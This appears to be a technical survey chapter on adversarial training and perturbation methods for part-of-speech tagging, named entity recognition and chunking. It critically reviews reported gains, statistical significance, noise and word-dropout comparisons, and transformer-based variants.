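| Entities, CoNLL-2003 (F1) | 91.22 | 91.56 | 0.34 | 3.9% |

With adversarial training, the tagger correctly labels about 52 more of the 129,654 test tokens in the Penn Treebank. Using a BiLSTM instead of a convolutional network to encode characters had made more than twice as much difference, 0.1 points on the development data. The share of sentences tagged without error rose from 59.08% to 59.61%, and dependency parsers did slightly better when they used tags from the adversarially trained tagger.

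### Results by language

Adversarial training raised tagging accuracy in all 27 Universal Dependencies languages tested. Yasunaga and colleagues report an average gain of about 0.25 points, though the gains calculated from their per-language scores average 0.23, with a median of 0.18. The gains ranged from 0.04 points in Italian to 0.86 in Finnish.

They conclude that AT prevents overfitting especially well in low-resource languages, which gained 0.35 points against 0.20 for the others. But taggers for low-resource languages make more errors without AT, so they have more room to improve. AT removed a smaller share of errors in the low-resource languages than in the others, even without Finnish, the most favourable case among the others. Tamil had the weakest baseline, at 82.91%, and AT removed only 1.5% of its errors.

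Word structure predicts a language's gain better than the amount of data does. The three largest gains were in Finnish, Hungarian and Estonian, related languages in which one word can take many endings. Across the eight languages that the paper marks as morphologically rich, AT removed about 7% of the errors, compared with about 4% in the other 19. Morphologically rich languages have more word forms that occur only a few times in training, and a regulariser may help most with these. German is an exception among the eight, with a gain of only 0.06 points.

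The paper also reports the best published accuracy in 22 of the 27 languages. In 19 of them, the baseline already beat the earlier taggers in the comparison, so AT was needed for first place only in Persian, Norwegian and Swedish.

### Variation between training runs

Two runs of the same tagger get different scores, because a random seed determines the starting weights, the order of the sentences and the units that dropout removes. For *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference*, Reimers and Gurevych (2017) trained Ma and Hovy's entity recogniser with 86 seeds. Its F1 on CoNLL-2003 ranged from 89.99 to 91.00, with a standard deviation of 0.24, and no run reached the published 91.21. For Lample and colleagues' recogniser, the standard deviation over 41 seeds was 0.18. Reimers and Gurevych also trained each of hundreds of randomly chosen configurations twice. The median gap between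 the two runs was 0.38 points for entities, 0.17 for chunking and 0.17 for tagging. The taggers had only 500 training sentences, so a tagger trained on the full Penn Treebank should vary less.

Yasunaga and colleagues report that all their gains are significant at the 5% level on a t-test. They don't give standard deviations, but one can work out how small these must have been. With three runs of each tagger, an ordinary two-sided test finds a gain $\Delta$ significant only if the standard deviation $s$ between runs satisfies

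$$s < \frac{\Delta}{2.78\sqrt{2/3}} \approx 0.44\,\Delta$$

where 2.78 is the critical value for four degrees of freedom. For entities, $s$ must be below 0.15, slightly less than the 0.18 and 0.24 that Reimers and Gurevych measured. For chunking it must be below 0.03, so that two runs would typically differ by about 0.03 points instead of 0.17. A carefully tuned tagger should be more stable than randomly chosen configurations, but probably not by that much. With three runs, a standard deviation can also come out small by luck.

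A second source of chance is the choice of test sentences. Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, retrained six published taggers on the Penn Treebank, first with the standard division into training and test data and then with 20 random ones. On the standard test set, the Stanford tagger significantly outperformed the LAPOS tagger, by 0.13 points. After a correction for repeated testing, it was significantly better in only one of the 20 random divisions, and it was worse in two. AT's gain on the standard test set is less than a third of that 0.13-point difference.

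Gorman and Bedrick used McNemar's test, which considers only the tokens that exactly one of two taggers labels correctly. If the taggers are equally good, each should be right on about half of these. A lead of 52 tokens is significant at the 5% level only if there are at most about 700 such tokens. The baseline and the AT tagger each make about 3,200 errors, so nearly nine in ten of their errors would have to fall on the same tokens for the lead to be significant. Taggers with the same architecture share many errors, but Yasunaga and colleagues don't report how many these two share.

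Annotation mistakes are a further problem. Reimers and Gurevych cite an error rate of about 3% in the Penn Treebank's labels, but they go too far in inferring that any improvement above 97% is probably due to chance. In Gorman and Bedrick's experiment, the tagger Flair (97.74%) was significantly better than NLP4J (97.42%) in all 20 random divisions. Flair's lead, however, was eight times AT's gain.

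The results on Universal Dependencies are more convincing because accuracy rose in all 27 languages. If AT made no difference, the chance of this would be about 1 in 134 million. Tuning $\alpha$ could have done little to fit chance differences between the treebanks, because it gave the same value for 26 of the 27. AT very probably raises tagging accuracy by a tenth or two of a point on average. The gains of 0.04 on the Penn Treebank and 0.07 in chunking are too small to establish on their own.

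### Learning curves

Yasunaga and colleagues also plotted development loss during training for English, French and Romanian. In Romanian, a low-resource language, the baseline's loss began to rise after 1,000 iterations despite dropout. With adversarial training (AT), it kept falling until 2,500 iterations and ended up about 0.4 lower. This is good evidence that AT limits overfitting more than dropout alone does.

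Yet Romanian accuracy rose only from 91.24% to 91.46%, removing 2.5% of the errors. The loss can fall sharply while few labels change, because it depends on the probability of the correct tag sequence and confident mistakes raise it most. AT may therefore have mainly made the tagger less confident in its mistakes, while correcting few of them. Early stopping also narrows the gap between AT and the baseline, because it lets the baseline use parameters from earlier in training, when it overfits less.

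### Rare and unseen words

Yasunaga and colleagues write in their abstract that AT "boosts tagging accuracy for rare/unseen words". To test this, they took the median of their three runs and grouped the test words by how often they occur in the training data. The table adds the approximate change in the number of errors, calculated from the accuracies and the size of each group.

| Occurrences in training | English accuracy | English errors | French accuracy | French errors |
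|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.25 → 92.01 | +8 | 87.64 → 87.92 | −1 |
| 1–10 | 95.36 → 95.52 | −12 | 94.05 → 94.88 | −7 |
| 10–100 | 96.03 → 96.10 | −15 | 94.03 → 94.03 | 0 |
| Over 100 | 98.19 → 98.23 | −39 | 98.43 → 98.50 | −3 |

The abstract's claim holds for rare words but not for unseen ones. On English words that never occur in training, accuracy fell by 0.24 points, and the French gain of 0.28 points amounts to one word out of 356. The body of the paper is more accurate than the abstract and reports no "meaningful improvements on unseen words". The introduction to a conference poster by Yasunaga and colleagues also repeats the claim about unseen words, but the poster's results mention only rare words and the neighbours of unseen ones.

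The English decline isn't good evidence of harm either. By McNemar's test, a difference of eight errors is significant only if one tagger is right and the other wrong on at most 16 of the 3,240 unseen words, which is unlikely for a group with about 250 errors.

Yasunaga and colleagues suggest that adversarial training helps a tagger learn words that appear at least a few times in the training data, but doesn't help it infer the tags of words that never appear there. This is plausible because training never perturbs or updates the vectors of unseen words, so adversarial training can affect how the tagger handles them only through their characters and the rest of the network.

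For rare words, adversarial training removed about 3% of the errors in English and 14% in French, although the French figure is based on seven words. Most of the English improvement came from common words, because they make up three quarters of the text.

Adversarial training also improved accuracy on words next to unseen words. In English, this accuracy rose from 97.76% to 98.06%, which removed 13% of the errors. Accuracy did not change for the neighbours of words that occurred 1 to 10 times in training, and it rose by less than 0.1 points for the neighbours of more frequent words. In French, accuracy on the neighbours of unseen words rose by 0.29 points, but this is a difference of only about two errors, and accuracy on the neighbours of fairly common words rose almost as much.

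The paper's explanation is that AT perturbs the whole sentence at once. To tag *duck* in *We saw the duck*, the tagger has to work despite shifts in the vectors for both *the* and *duck*, so it learns not to depend too heavily on the exact value of any neighbour's vector. This would help when a neighbour is an unseen word, because its vector is unreliable. The English result fits this account well, but it comes from one run of each tagger and amounts to about 19 errors.

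### Embeddings grouped by part of speech

Miyato and colleagues found that AT pushed *bad* away from *good* in a sentiment classifier, and concluded that it improves the quality of word embeddings. Yasunaga and colleagues looked for a similar effect in taggers by measuring the average cosine similarity between words with the same part of speech. They compared nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and left out words with more than one tag.

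| Embeddings | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.359 | 0.299 |
| After ordinary training | 0.422 | 0.373 |
| After AT | 0.424 | 0.379 |

The paper describes AT's embeddings as cleaner, with higher similarity in every group, but the similarity of English adjectives fell from 0.309 to 0.306. Ordinary training also accounts for 97% of the increase in similarity in English and over 90% in French.

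Similarity within each group is also a weak measure because it would rise if all the word vectors moved closer together, which would not help a tagger tell nouns from verbs. A comparison with the similarity between groups would settle this, but the paper doesn't include one. The perturbations that produced the tightest groups were also too large for the best tagging accuracy. Tighter groups are therefore at best a side effect of AT and don't explain its gains in accuracy well.

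### Independent results on entity recognition

Bekoulis and colleagues added adversarial training to a BiLSTM that finds entities and the relations between them, such as which person lives in which place. They compute a single perturbation of the embeddings to raise the combined loss of the two tasks. The table gives F1 on four datasets. CoNLL04 has a second result, for a setting where the model is given each entity's boundaries and only has to choose its type.

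| Dataset | Entities, ordinary | Entities, AT | Relations, ordinary | Relations, AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE04 (English news) | 81.16 | 81.64 | 47.14 | 47.45 |
| CoNLL04 (English news) | 83.04 | 83.61 | 61.04 | 61.95 |
| CoNLL04, boundaries given | 93.26 | 93.04 | 67.01 | 67.99 |
| DREC (Dutch property advertisements) | 81.39 | 82.04 | 52.26 | 53.12 |
| ADE (side effects of drugs) | 86.40 | 86.73 | 74.58 | 75.52 |

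When the model had to find the entities itself, adversarial training (AT) removed between 2.4% and 3.5% of the errors, close to the 3.9% that Yasunaga and colleagues reported. When the entity boundaries were given, F1 fell by 0.22 points, although the paper concludes that AT improves each task separately. The model in this test chose each entity's type independently instead of using a CRF. Three of the other four results are averages over five or ten splits of the data, which makes them steadier than single scores, but the paper does not report how much the scores varied.

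Bekoulis and colleagues also found that models trained with AT came close to their best score after fewer epochs. This doesn't necessarily save time, since each AT epoch takes about twice as long.

Chen and colleagues compared AT with SeqVAT and, in doing so, independently replicated Yasunaga and colleagues' chunking and entity recognition results, with slightly larger gains on the same two English datasets. Without the CRF, AT raised F1 on seven of Chen and colleagues' eight datasets but lowered it from 89.55 to 89.36 on spoken requests for news.

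*Dual Adversarial Neural Transfer for Low-Resource Named Entity Recognition* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports the largest gains. Its full system, DATNet, combines AT with a form of domain-adversarial training and transfers knowledge from English news to Spanish, Dutch or Twitter text. The paper also tests AT alone on an ordinary LSTM tagger with a CRF. There, AT raised F1 from 85.35 to 86.12 on Spanish and from 44.37 to 47.41 on a set of English tweets, removing over 5% of the errors in each case.

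The baseline figures are averages of ten runs, with standard deviations of 0.15 for Spanish and 0.31 for the tweets. The figures for AT may be best runs, because the same table lists the best run of the full system. Compared with the baseline's best runs, AT would still gain 0.59 and 2.45 points, several times the standard deviations. This is the clearest evidence from any experiment on LSTM taggers that AT improved results on a particular dataset.

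The word embeddings stayed fixed during training in this experiment, so adversarial training could not have made them cleaner. This is further evidence that it works mainly through the rest of the network.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues also trained on very small samples.

| Training sentences | Spanish, ordinary | Spanish, AT | Tweets, ordinary | Tweets, AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.53 | 19.23 | 3.80 | 4.34 |
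| 50 | 42.18 | 41.01 | 14.07 | 16.87 |
| 100 | 48.35 | 50.46 | 17.99 | 18.43 |
| 200 | 63.66 | 64.83 | 26.20 | 26.32 |
| 500 | 68.83 | 70.85 | 31.78 | 35.68 |
| 1,000 | 76.69 | 77.91 | 36.99 | 41.69 |

Adversarial training (AT) lowered Spanish F1 with 10 or 50 training sentences and raised it by one to two points with 100 or more. On tweets, the gains were largest with 500 and 1,000 sentences. Scores from such small samples depend heavily on which sentences are included, so the individual differences mean little, but there is no sign that AT helps most when data are scarcest. A tagger trained on a handful of sentences has learned too little for smoothing to help and needs another source of information. Transfer from English raised Spanish F1 with 10 sentences from 21.53 to as much as 39.72.

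Adversarial training (AT) also helped taggers that used transfer learning. On the full datasets, it raised the scores of all 12 versions of the transfer system that the paper compares. On the small samples, it raised scores in 23 of 24 comparisons. On the full set of tweets, AT added between 0.8 and 2.1 points to the transfer systems and 3.0 points to the plain tagger, so some of its benefit there overlaps with the benefit of more data.

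The best perturbation size also depended on the amount of data. When the full system was trained on 10% of the Spanish data, F1 rose steadily from 75.90 to 78.13 as the limit $\epsilon$ on the Spanish perturbation grew from 1 to 9. With 20% of the data or more, F1 varied by less than a point over the same range, with no clear trend. A larger $\epsilon$ regularises more strongly, so it makes sense that small datasets need it. A study that fixes $\epsilon$ at a value suited to a large dataset may understate the benefit of AT on a small one.

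Across these studies, AT usually removes between 2% and 6% of a tagger's errors. The true average is probably somewhat lower because, as Gorman and Bedrick point out, experiments that show no improvement on a standard test set are seldom published. The few declines mentioned here all appear in papers that report a gain overall.

### The move to pretrained models

Pretrained transformers have since replaced the LSTM taggers used in all these experiments. The survey *Recent Advances in Named Entity Recognition* (2024) describes transfer learning with transformers as a significant improvement. In *ASTRAL*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2020) compared published results on CoNLL-2003 and found that no system had reached an F1 of 92 before pretrained language models. BERT scored 92.81, beating Yasunaga and colleagues' baseline by 1.59 points, a margin almost five times the gain from adversarial training.

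Wang, Xu and colleagues tested AT on a BiLSTM-CRF that uses contextual word vectors from a pretrained language model. AT raised F1 from 92.92 to 93.18 on CoNLL-2003, from 88.77 to 89.23 on OntoNotes (a larger collection with 18 entity types), and from 49.15 to 49.65 on social media text. The gain on CoNLL-2003 is a 3.7% reduction in error, about the same as with ordinary embeddings, which suggests that AT still helps when the word vectors are better.

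This evidence is limited because the paper gives only one score per model and doesn't report the variation between runs. It also counts each word of an entity separately, so a recogniser that finds only *Mark* in *Mark Watney* gets partial credit, and the scores are not comparable with the usual span F1.

The third is the perturbation itself, which Wang, Xu and colleagues add to features inside the network instead of to the word vectors alone. They multiply each coordinate of the gradient $d$ by the value $x_j$ of the feature it belongs to, so the predicted change in the loss is

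$$\frac{\epsilon}{\lVert d \rVert}\sum_j x_j\, d_j^2$$

A feature with a negative value moves in the direction that lowers the loss, and if such features dominate, the whole perturbation makes the example easier. The reported gains may come partly from perturbing the features at all, not only from perturbing them in the direction that most increases the loss.

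## Whether the adversarial direction matters, compared with noise and word removal

Adversarial training (AT) perturbs a tagger's input in a chosen direction. Its gains could come from the perturbation itself or from the choice of direction, and if random noise worked as well, training could skip the extra backward pass. For small perturbations of LSTM models, the direction seems to matter. But larger perturbations that need no gradient, such as removing words at random, have often improved accuracy as much as AT or more.

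### The geometry of random noise

Suppose $r$ is a random vector of length $\epsilon$, equally likely to point in any direction. To first order, it changes the loss by

$$g^\top r = \epsilon \lVert g \rVert_2 \cos\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between $r$ and the gradient. In $D$ dimensions, $\cos\varphi$ averages zero and its square averages $1/D$, so the typical size of the change is

$$\frac{\epsilon \lVert g \rVert_2}{\sqrt D}$$

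An adversarial perturbation of the same length as the noise changes the loss by $\epsilon \lVert g \rVert_2$. In *They duck*, which has only four coordinates, noise has half that effect, 0.13 instead of 0.26. Noise has about 2% of the adversarial effect in a 20-word sentence with $D = 2{,}000$, and about 0.4% in an average IMDB review. For its typical effect to match the adversarial one in the 20-word sentence, noise would need a length of about 20, nearly half the length of the input, instead of 0.45.

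Noise also lowers the loss about as often as it raises it. Averaged over many random vectors, the first-order changes cancel, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\left[L(s+r)\right] - L(s) \approx \frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\cdot\frac{\text{tr}(\nabla^2 L)}{D}$$

The last fraction is the average curvature of the loss across all directions. Training on noise therefore mainly discourages curvature, while AT discourages a steep gradient.

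VAT has no first-order term, so the comparison depends on the curvature matrix $H$ of the divergence. On average, noise has a fraction $\text{tr}(H)/(D\lambda_{\max})$ of the effect of the worst perturbation of the same size, where $D$ is the number of input dimensions and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $H$. A classifier with two labels has at most one sensitive direction, so this fraction is $1/D$, or 0.05% with $D = 2{,}000$. A tagger has many more sensitive directions. If a 20-word sentence had one per word, all equally sensitive, the fraction would rise to 1%, and noise would still have far less effect than the adversarial direction.

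### Experiments with noise

Miyato and colleagues call it a "common misconception" that adversarial training is equivalent to training on noisy examples. To test this, they replaced the adversarial perturbation with Gaussian noise. Sato and colleagues repeated the test on IMDB with their own implementation. The table gives error rates on the test set.

| Training | IMDB, Miyato et al. | IMDB, Sato et al. | DBpedia, Miyato et al. |
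|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.39% | 7.05% | 0.90% |
| Random noise | 7.20% | 6.74% | 0.85% |
| AT | 6.21% | 6.12% | 0.79% |
| Random noise, with unlabelled text | 6.78% | 6.44% | – |
| VAT, with unlabelled text | 5.91% | 5.69% | – |

The adversarial direction did best in every comparison, but noise produced between 16% and 45% of the improvement, far more than expected from the geometry. Some of the gain from noise may be chance, since each entry is a single score and noise on labelled IMDB reviews corrected only about 48 of 25,000 in Miyato and colleagues' experiment. The approximations above may also miss part of what noise does to a real network.

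A fair test would tune the length of the noise separately, because noise may need to be longer. Miyato and colleagues mention tuning the length limit only for the adversarial methods. Sato and colleagues describe their noise as a random vector of length 1 for each word, which gives a total length of about 15 over a 239-word review. Their adversarial perturbation was limited to a length of 5, so the noise did not do worse because of a shorter length.

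These are all classification tasks. The closest evidence for sequence labelling is Sato and colleagues' experiment on grammatical error detection, where AT raised $F_{0.5}$ by about three points and noise raised it by only 0.69. Each method again has only one score, but a gap of more than two points is large compared with most effects of AT on taggers.

Sato and colleagues also tried moving each vector towards randomly chosen words among its ten nearest neighbours. On labelled IMDB reviews, this gave an error of 6.69%, hardly better than noise. Moving each vector towards the single most harmful neighbour gave 6.64%, while weighting all ten directions by the gradient gave 6.08%. A more harmful direction isn't always better, however. With unlabelled text, random neighbours gave 6.08% and the most harmful one 6.30%.

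In pretrained transformers, the adversarial direction may have no advantage over random noise. *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse* (Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2020) introduces R3F, which adds normal or uniform noise to the embeddings and penalises the resulting change in the model's predictions. The paper compares R3F with two adversarial methods, FreeLB and SMART, the second of which also penalises changed predictions. On a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical, ordinary fine-tuning scored 68.0, SMART 70.6, FreeLB 71.1 and R3F 71.2. On a large test of inference between sentences, SMART and R3F both reached 91.1%. R3F takes the equivalent of four forward passes per training step, compared with at least six for the adversarial methods.

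The R3F scores are the best of ten runs, and the scores for SMART and FreeLB come from other papers, so small differences mean little. SMART is still a close comparison to R3F because it uses the same penalty and differs mainly in searching for the worst direction. Aghajanyan and colleagues argue that these methods work by stopping fine-tuning from degrading what the model learned in pretraining. If so, a small disturbance in any direction might be enough.

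Random noise is also used in training language models to follow instructions. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) describes NEFTune, which adds uniform noise to the embeddings during this training.

### Removing words

Word dropout disturbs the input much more because it hides whole words. Clark, Luong and colleagues (2018), in *Semi-Supervised Sequence Modeling with Cross-View Training*, compared it with VAT on six tagging and parsing tasks. Word dropout uses unlabelled sentences in the same way as VAT, but has a 10% chance of replacing each word with a "removed" marker. The table gives averages over five runs.

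| Task | Labelled text only | VAT | Word dropout | Cross-view training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supertagging (accuracy) | 94.94 | 95.07 | 95.20 | 95.65 |
| Chunking (F1) | 95.10 | 95.06 | 95.79 | 96.58 |
| Entities, CoNLL-2003 (F1) | 91.16 | 91.75 | 92.14 | 92.34 |
| Entities, OntoNotes (F1) | 87.48 | 87.91 | 88.06 | 88.68 |
| Part-of-speech tagging (accuracy) | 97.60 | 97.64 | 97.66 | 97.70 |
| Dependency parsing (UAS) | 95.08 | 95.44 | 95.56 | 95.86 |
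| Dependency parsing (LAS) | 93.27 | 93.72 | 93.80 | 94.06 |

Word dropout scored higher than VAT on every measure. Its lead is several times the standard deviation between runs for chunking, CoNLL-2003 entities and supertagging, which gives each word a detailed grammatical category that specifies how it combines with its neighbours. The lead could be chance for part-of-speech tagging and LAS. Clark and colleagues chose VAT's perturbation limit to suit the task but used the same word dropout rate throughout, so a lack of tuning does not explain VAT's lower scores.

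Cross-view training, their own method, extends the idea of hidden words by adding small prediction networks that exist only during training and receive only part of the sentence. In *They traveled to Washington by plane*, one of them is trained to match the full model's prediction for *Washington* from only *They traveled to*. The small networks share the BiLSTM with the full model, so training them also improves the full model. The most useful ones do not receive the word they are labelling. Removing them lowered the entity score on development data by 0.4 points, compared with 0.2 for those that receive the word and one side of its context, which suggests that learning to infer a label from context is especially valuable.

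VAT and word dropout disturb the input by very different amounts, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of direction. If the embeddings are normalised, a 300-dimensional word vector typically has a length of about 17. Removing one word then moves the input roughly 35 times as far as VAT's limit of 0.5 for the whole sentence. The experiment shows that a very large disturbance with no chosen direction can beat a tiny one in the worst direction, but the worst direction could still work better if both disturbances were the same length.

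VAT may also have done unusually badly in Clark and colleagues' experiments. Their tagger used a softmax for each token and no CRF, a design that SeqVAT's developers criticised for ignoring label transitions. On chunking, VAT with unlabelled text did slightly worse than training on labelled text alone. In the SeqVAT experiments, per-token VAT with unlabelled text reached 96.12 on the same test, above Clark and colleagues' word dropout, even though the two studies' baselines were only 0.08 points apart. Training details must therefore matter at least as much as the choice between VAT and word dropout.

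Clark and colleagues found a clearer benefit from the adversarial direction in images. With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, cross-view training alone had an error rate of 14.63%. Adding random noise to the images reduced it to 13.80%, and adversarial perturbations reduced it to 12.01%. The researchers attribute VAT's better results on images to pixels being naturally continuous.

Studies of other language tasks also found that simpler perturbations could compete with adversarial training. Takase and Kiyono (2021), in *Rethinking Perturbations in Encoder-Decoders for Fast Training*, trained a large transformer to translate English into German and scored it with BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. The average score was 26.88 without perturbation, 27.34 with adversarial perturbations, 27.52 with word dropout and 27.57 with random word replacement. Adversarial training ran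 at a third of the speed of word dropout and word replacement.

With only 160,000 sentence pairs, adversarial perturbations did better than word dropout after the same number of updates. BLEU was 35.22 without perturbation, 35.64 with word dropout and 36.09 with adversarial perturbations. Doubling the updates for word dropout, which roughly equalised training time, raised its BLEU to 36.06. Takase and Kiyono did not report a run with twice the updates and no perturbation, so longer training may account for some of that increase. Most tagging datasets are much smaller than this one, so the larger experiment is not enough reason to dismiss the adversarial direction for taggers.

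They also replaced 10% of the words in the test sentences at random. BLEU fell to 17.80 for the model trained without perturbations and 18.08 for the adversarially trained one, but only to 23.13 for a model trained on sentences with words replaced by others with similar embeddings. In this test, training on gradient-based perturbations gave almost no protection against replaced words.

In *A Simple but Tough-to-Beat Data Augmentation Approach for Natural Language Understanding*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned the transformer RoBERTa on eight sentence-level tasks while erasing words from the input embeddings. Erasing a continuous span gave an average score of 90.3, compared with 89.8 for FreeLB and 90.0 for SMART. The lead over SMART comes entirely from two of the eight tasks, and SMART did better on two others. They also penalised differences between the model's predictions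 on the original and erased versions, so the erasing accounts for only part of the result.

On one of the tasks, they got the best results by erasing 10% of a sentence as a span or 15% as separate words. They suggest that larger gaps may change the correct label. Taggers face this problem even with a small gap, because they still have to label the missing word. The context gives enough information to label *Washington*, but often it doesn't, and the tagger is then trained to predict a label that no reader could infer.

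### Masked adversarial training

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020) argue in *Enhance Robustness of Sequence Labelling with Masked Adversarial Training* that small perturbations and hidden words help with different problems. Their example is *I went to Massachusetts by car*. If *Connecticut* replaces *Massachusetts*, adversarial training should help because the two names have similar embeddings. If *Kiyomizu-Dera*, a temple in Kyoto, replaces it, the new embedding may be far from the original, and the tagger has to use *went to* and *by car* to recognise a location.

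AT probably covers a smaller region around each word than this argument implies. The word perturbation is limited to 0.4 for a whole sentence, while two unrelated normalised vectors with 300 dimensions are about 24 apart. Even *Connecticut* may well lie outside that region. The case for teaching the tagger to use context does not depend on the region's size.

Masked adversarial training changes the perturbed half of the objective as follows:

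1. Compute the usual adversarial perturbation for each sentence.
2. Select 6% of the sentences at random, and one word in each.
3. Replace that word with a mask symbol 90% of the time, and otherwise with another word, chosen to be somewhat similar but not too close.
4. Add the perturbation and train the tagger to predict the original labels.

The table gives results on CoNLL-2003 and CoNLL-2000. The scores for unseen words are based on tokens instead of spans, so they cannot be compared with the overall scores.

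| Training | Entities | Chunking | Entities, unseen words | Chunking, unseen words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.20 | 95.18 | 94.29 | 95.67 |
| Masking alone | 91.35 | 95.24 | – | – |
| AT | 91.63 | 95.30 | 94.73 | 96.45 |
| Both | 92.12 | 95.47 | 95.12 | 96.86 |

For entities, combining masking and AT gained 0.92 points, more than the 0.58 points they gained separately. Standard deviations over five runs were at most 0.08, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The two methods seem to complement each other.

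Masking alone did worse than AT, apparently the opposite of what Clark and colleagues found, but it hid far fewer words than they did. It masked one word in 6% of sentences, which is about 0.4% of all words if sentences average 15 words. Clark and colleagues removed 10% of words and also used unlabelled text. Masking might have matched AT at a higher rate.

Chen and colleagues also conclude that replacing words with similar ones works better than replacing them with random ones, but the difference is probably due to chance. The choice affects only about one sentence in 170, and entity F1 was 92.12 with similar words (standard deviation 0.07) and 92.04 with random ones (standard deviation 0.10).

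On unseen words, AT removed about 8% of the entity errors and 18% of the chunking errors, and the combination removed 15% and 27%. Chen and colleagues give no standard deviations for unseen words, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Yasunaga and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in part-of-speech tags for unseen words. The tasks may explain the difference, because a word's chunk often depends on its neighbours, while its spelling may reveal its part of speech.

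They illustrate the benefit of context with the headline *Radio Romania news headlines*, in which *Radio Romania* is an organisation, although *Romania* is always a location in the training data. The baseline and the AT tagger both mislabelled the phrase, while the tagger with masking learned to give the correct labels a probability above 0.8. This is only one example, but small shifts in the word vectors are unlikely to fix this kind of mistake.

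The baseline and AT scores are identical to those in the SeqVAT paper, which comes from the same team, so they aren't independent evidence for AT. The diagram of the tagger labels the word vectors as GloVe, a widely used pretrained set, which may explain why SeqVAT's baseline seemed too accurate for random word vectors.

Masking also helped when the tagger received context-dependent vectors from ELMo, a pretrained language model. Entity F1 was 92.40 with ordinary training, 92.75 with AT and 92.98 with masked AT. For chunking, the scores were 96.52, 96.63 and 96.94.

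### Misleading names

*Romania* is an example of name regularity bias, where a recogniser relies on the name and ignores the context. *Context-aware Adversarial Training for Name Regularity Bias in Named Entity Recognition* (Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues, 2021) uses this term and gives the example of recognisers that labelled *Gonzales* as a person in a sentence that describes it as a small city.

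The NRB test set contains 5,275 Wikipedia sentences, each with a one-word name whose type is clear from the nearby words. It includes only sentences that a standard recogniser got confidently wrong and a language model that saw only the context got right. Low scores on NRB are therefore partly a result of this selection. Easier sentences with the same names were also collected to check that Wikipedia text was not the problem, and every model scored at least 92 on them.

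The best LSTM tagger trained on CoNLL-2003 scored 38.3 on NRB, while fine-tuned BERT scored about 75.5. Their scores on the ordinary CoNLL-2003 test set were within a point, so clean accuracy hardly reveals the LSTM's weakness.

Ghaddar and colleagues tried two ways of making names less reliable during training. One adds copies of the training sentences with the name masked. The other adds a learned noise vector to the name instead of taking a gradient step. Each ordered pair of types, such as location to person, has its own vector. They assign a random false type to 80% of the names that have enough ordinary words beside them, and add the matching vector. An extra output layer learns to predict the false type, which makes the vector a misleading clue, while the main output still has to predict the true type.

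The table gives F1 for BERT-large.

| Training | CoNLL-2003 test | NRB, trained on CoNLL-2003 | OntoNotes test | NRB, trained on OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.8 | 75.6 | 89.9 | 75.4 |
| Masked names | 92.9 | 82.9 | 89.8 | 77.3 |
| Learned noise | 92.7 | 86.1 | 90.1 | 85.8 |
| Both | 92.8 | 87.7 | 89.7 | 87.6 |

Learned noise did better than masking, especially with OntoNotes. A misleading clue may reduce the model's reliance on names more than a missing one does. But the two methods also perturb different numbers of examples, and Ghaddar and colleagues did not try random vectors of the same length as the learned ones. Their experiment shows that perturbing names helps, but not that the learned direction is necessary.

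In a harder test, they swapped names at random across the CoNLL-2003 test set, regardless of type. Learned noise raised F1 from 25.5 to 32.0. Scores stayed low partly because some sentences, such as *James won the league*, fit several types of name, so the right one can't be inferred.

The emphasis on context may reduce accuracy somewhat on ordinary text. Ghaddar and colleagues repeated the experiment in seven other languages, and learned noise raised the score on translated versions of NRB in all seven. On the ordinary test sets, the LSTM taggers' scores fell in all seven languages, by between 0.5 and 1.0 points, and BERT's fell in six. The researchers describe these losses as statistically insignificant overall.

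## Embedding perturbation in pretrained transformer taggers

Most taggers discussed so far learned nearly everything except their word vectors from labelled sentences. A pretrained transformer such as BERT has also learned from a huge amount of unlabelled text. To turn it into a tagger, researchers add a small classifier on top and train the whole network for a few passes over the labelled data. Adversarial training (AT) needs little adaptation, because a transformer also starts from a table of embeddings. In entity recognition, AT still usually removes a few percent of the errors, though there are exceptions. Methods designed for transformers have shown little advantage over a single gradient step.

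### What changes inside the model

A transformer's vocabulary contains whole words and pieces of words. In an example from *Small Data, Big Noise*, *reactivate* is a single item, but a misspelling of it splits into *react*, *via* and *te*. A tagger usually predicts a word's label from its first piece, while AT perturbs the vectors of all its pieces. This could help with unseen words. AT never perturbs their vectors in an LSTM tagger, but in a transformer it can perturb the vectors of their pieces, which probably occur in other training words.

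BERT adds a vector $p_i$ for the position in the sentence to the embedding $v_i$ of each piece. Zhu and colleagues perturb only the piece embeddings and leave the positions alone. In a model that simply adds the two, this restriction has no effect, because

$$(v_i + r_i) + p_i = v_i + (p_i + r_i)$$

The perturbation $r_i$ can therefore resemble a change of position as well as a change of word. DeBERTa, a later transformer, keeps content and position in separate vectors, so perturbing the content vector does not change the position vector.

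BERT next applies layer normalisation (LN), which rescales each vector $z_i = v_i + p_i$ to a standard mean and spread. This doesn't stop training from escaping the perturbation by lengthening the embeddings, because if they all grow by a factor of $c$, the perturbation in effect shrinks by the same factor:

$$\text{LN}(c z_i + r_i) = \text{LN}(z_i + r_i/c)$$

*DeBERTa* (2020) describes a related problem. Embedding lengths vary between words and between models, and the variation grows in models with billions of parameters, which makes AT unstable. The paper's solution, scale-invariant fine-tuning, normalises the word embeddings before perturbing them. The paper reports a substantial improvement, especially in larger models, but leaves a full study to future work. It uses the method only on its largest model, which narrowly beat the human score on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding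 tasks. That model also had a new architecture and more pretraining data, so its score is weak evidence for the value of perturbation.

One can also perturb a transformer's hidden layers. *Small Data, Big Noise* tested this with BERT on Banking77, a dataset for identifying what bank customers are asking for. Accuracy was 57.64% with perturbed embeddings and below 7% with perturbations at the first, fifth or tenth layer. The paper attributes this to perturbed hidden states that no real sentence could produce. However, it elsewhere reports 72.86% with perturbed embeddings and 66.42% without perturbation, in what appears to be the same set-up. The size of the perturbation may also have been wrong for the hidden layers. Wang, Xu and colleagues improved their entity recogniser by perturbing features inside the network, so the embedding layer is a sensible default but not the only workable choice.

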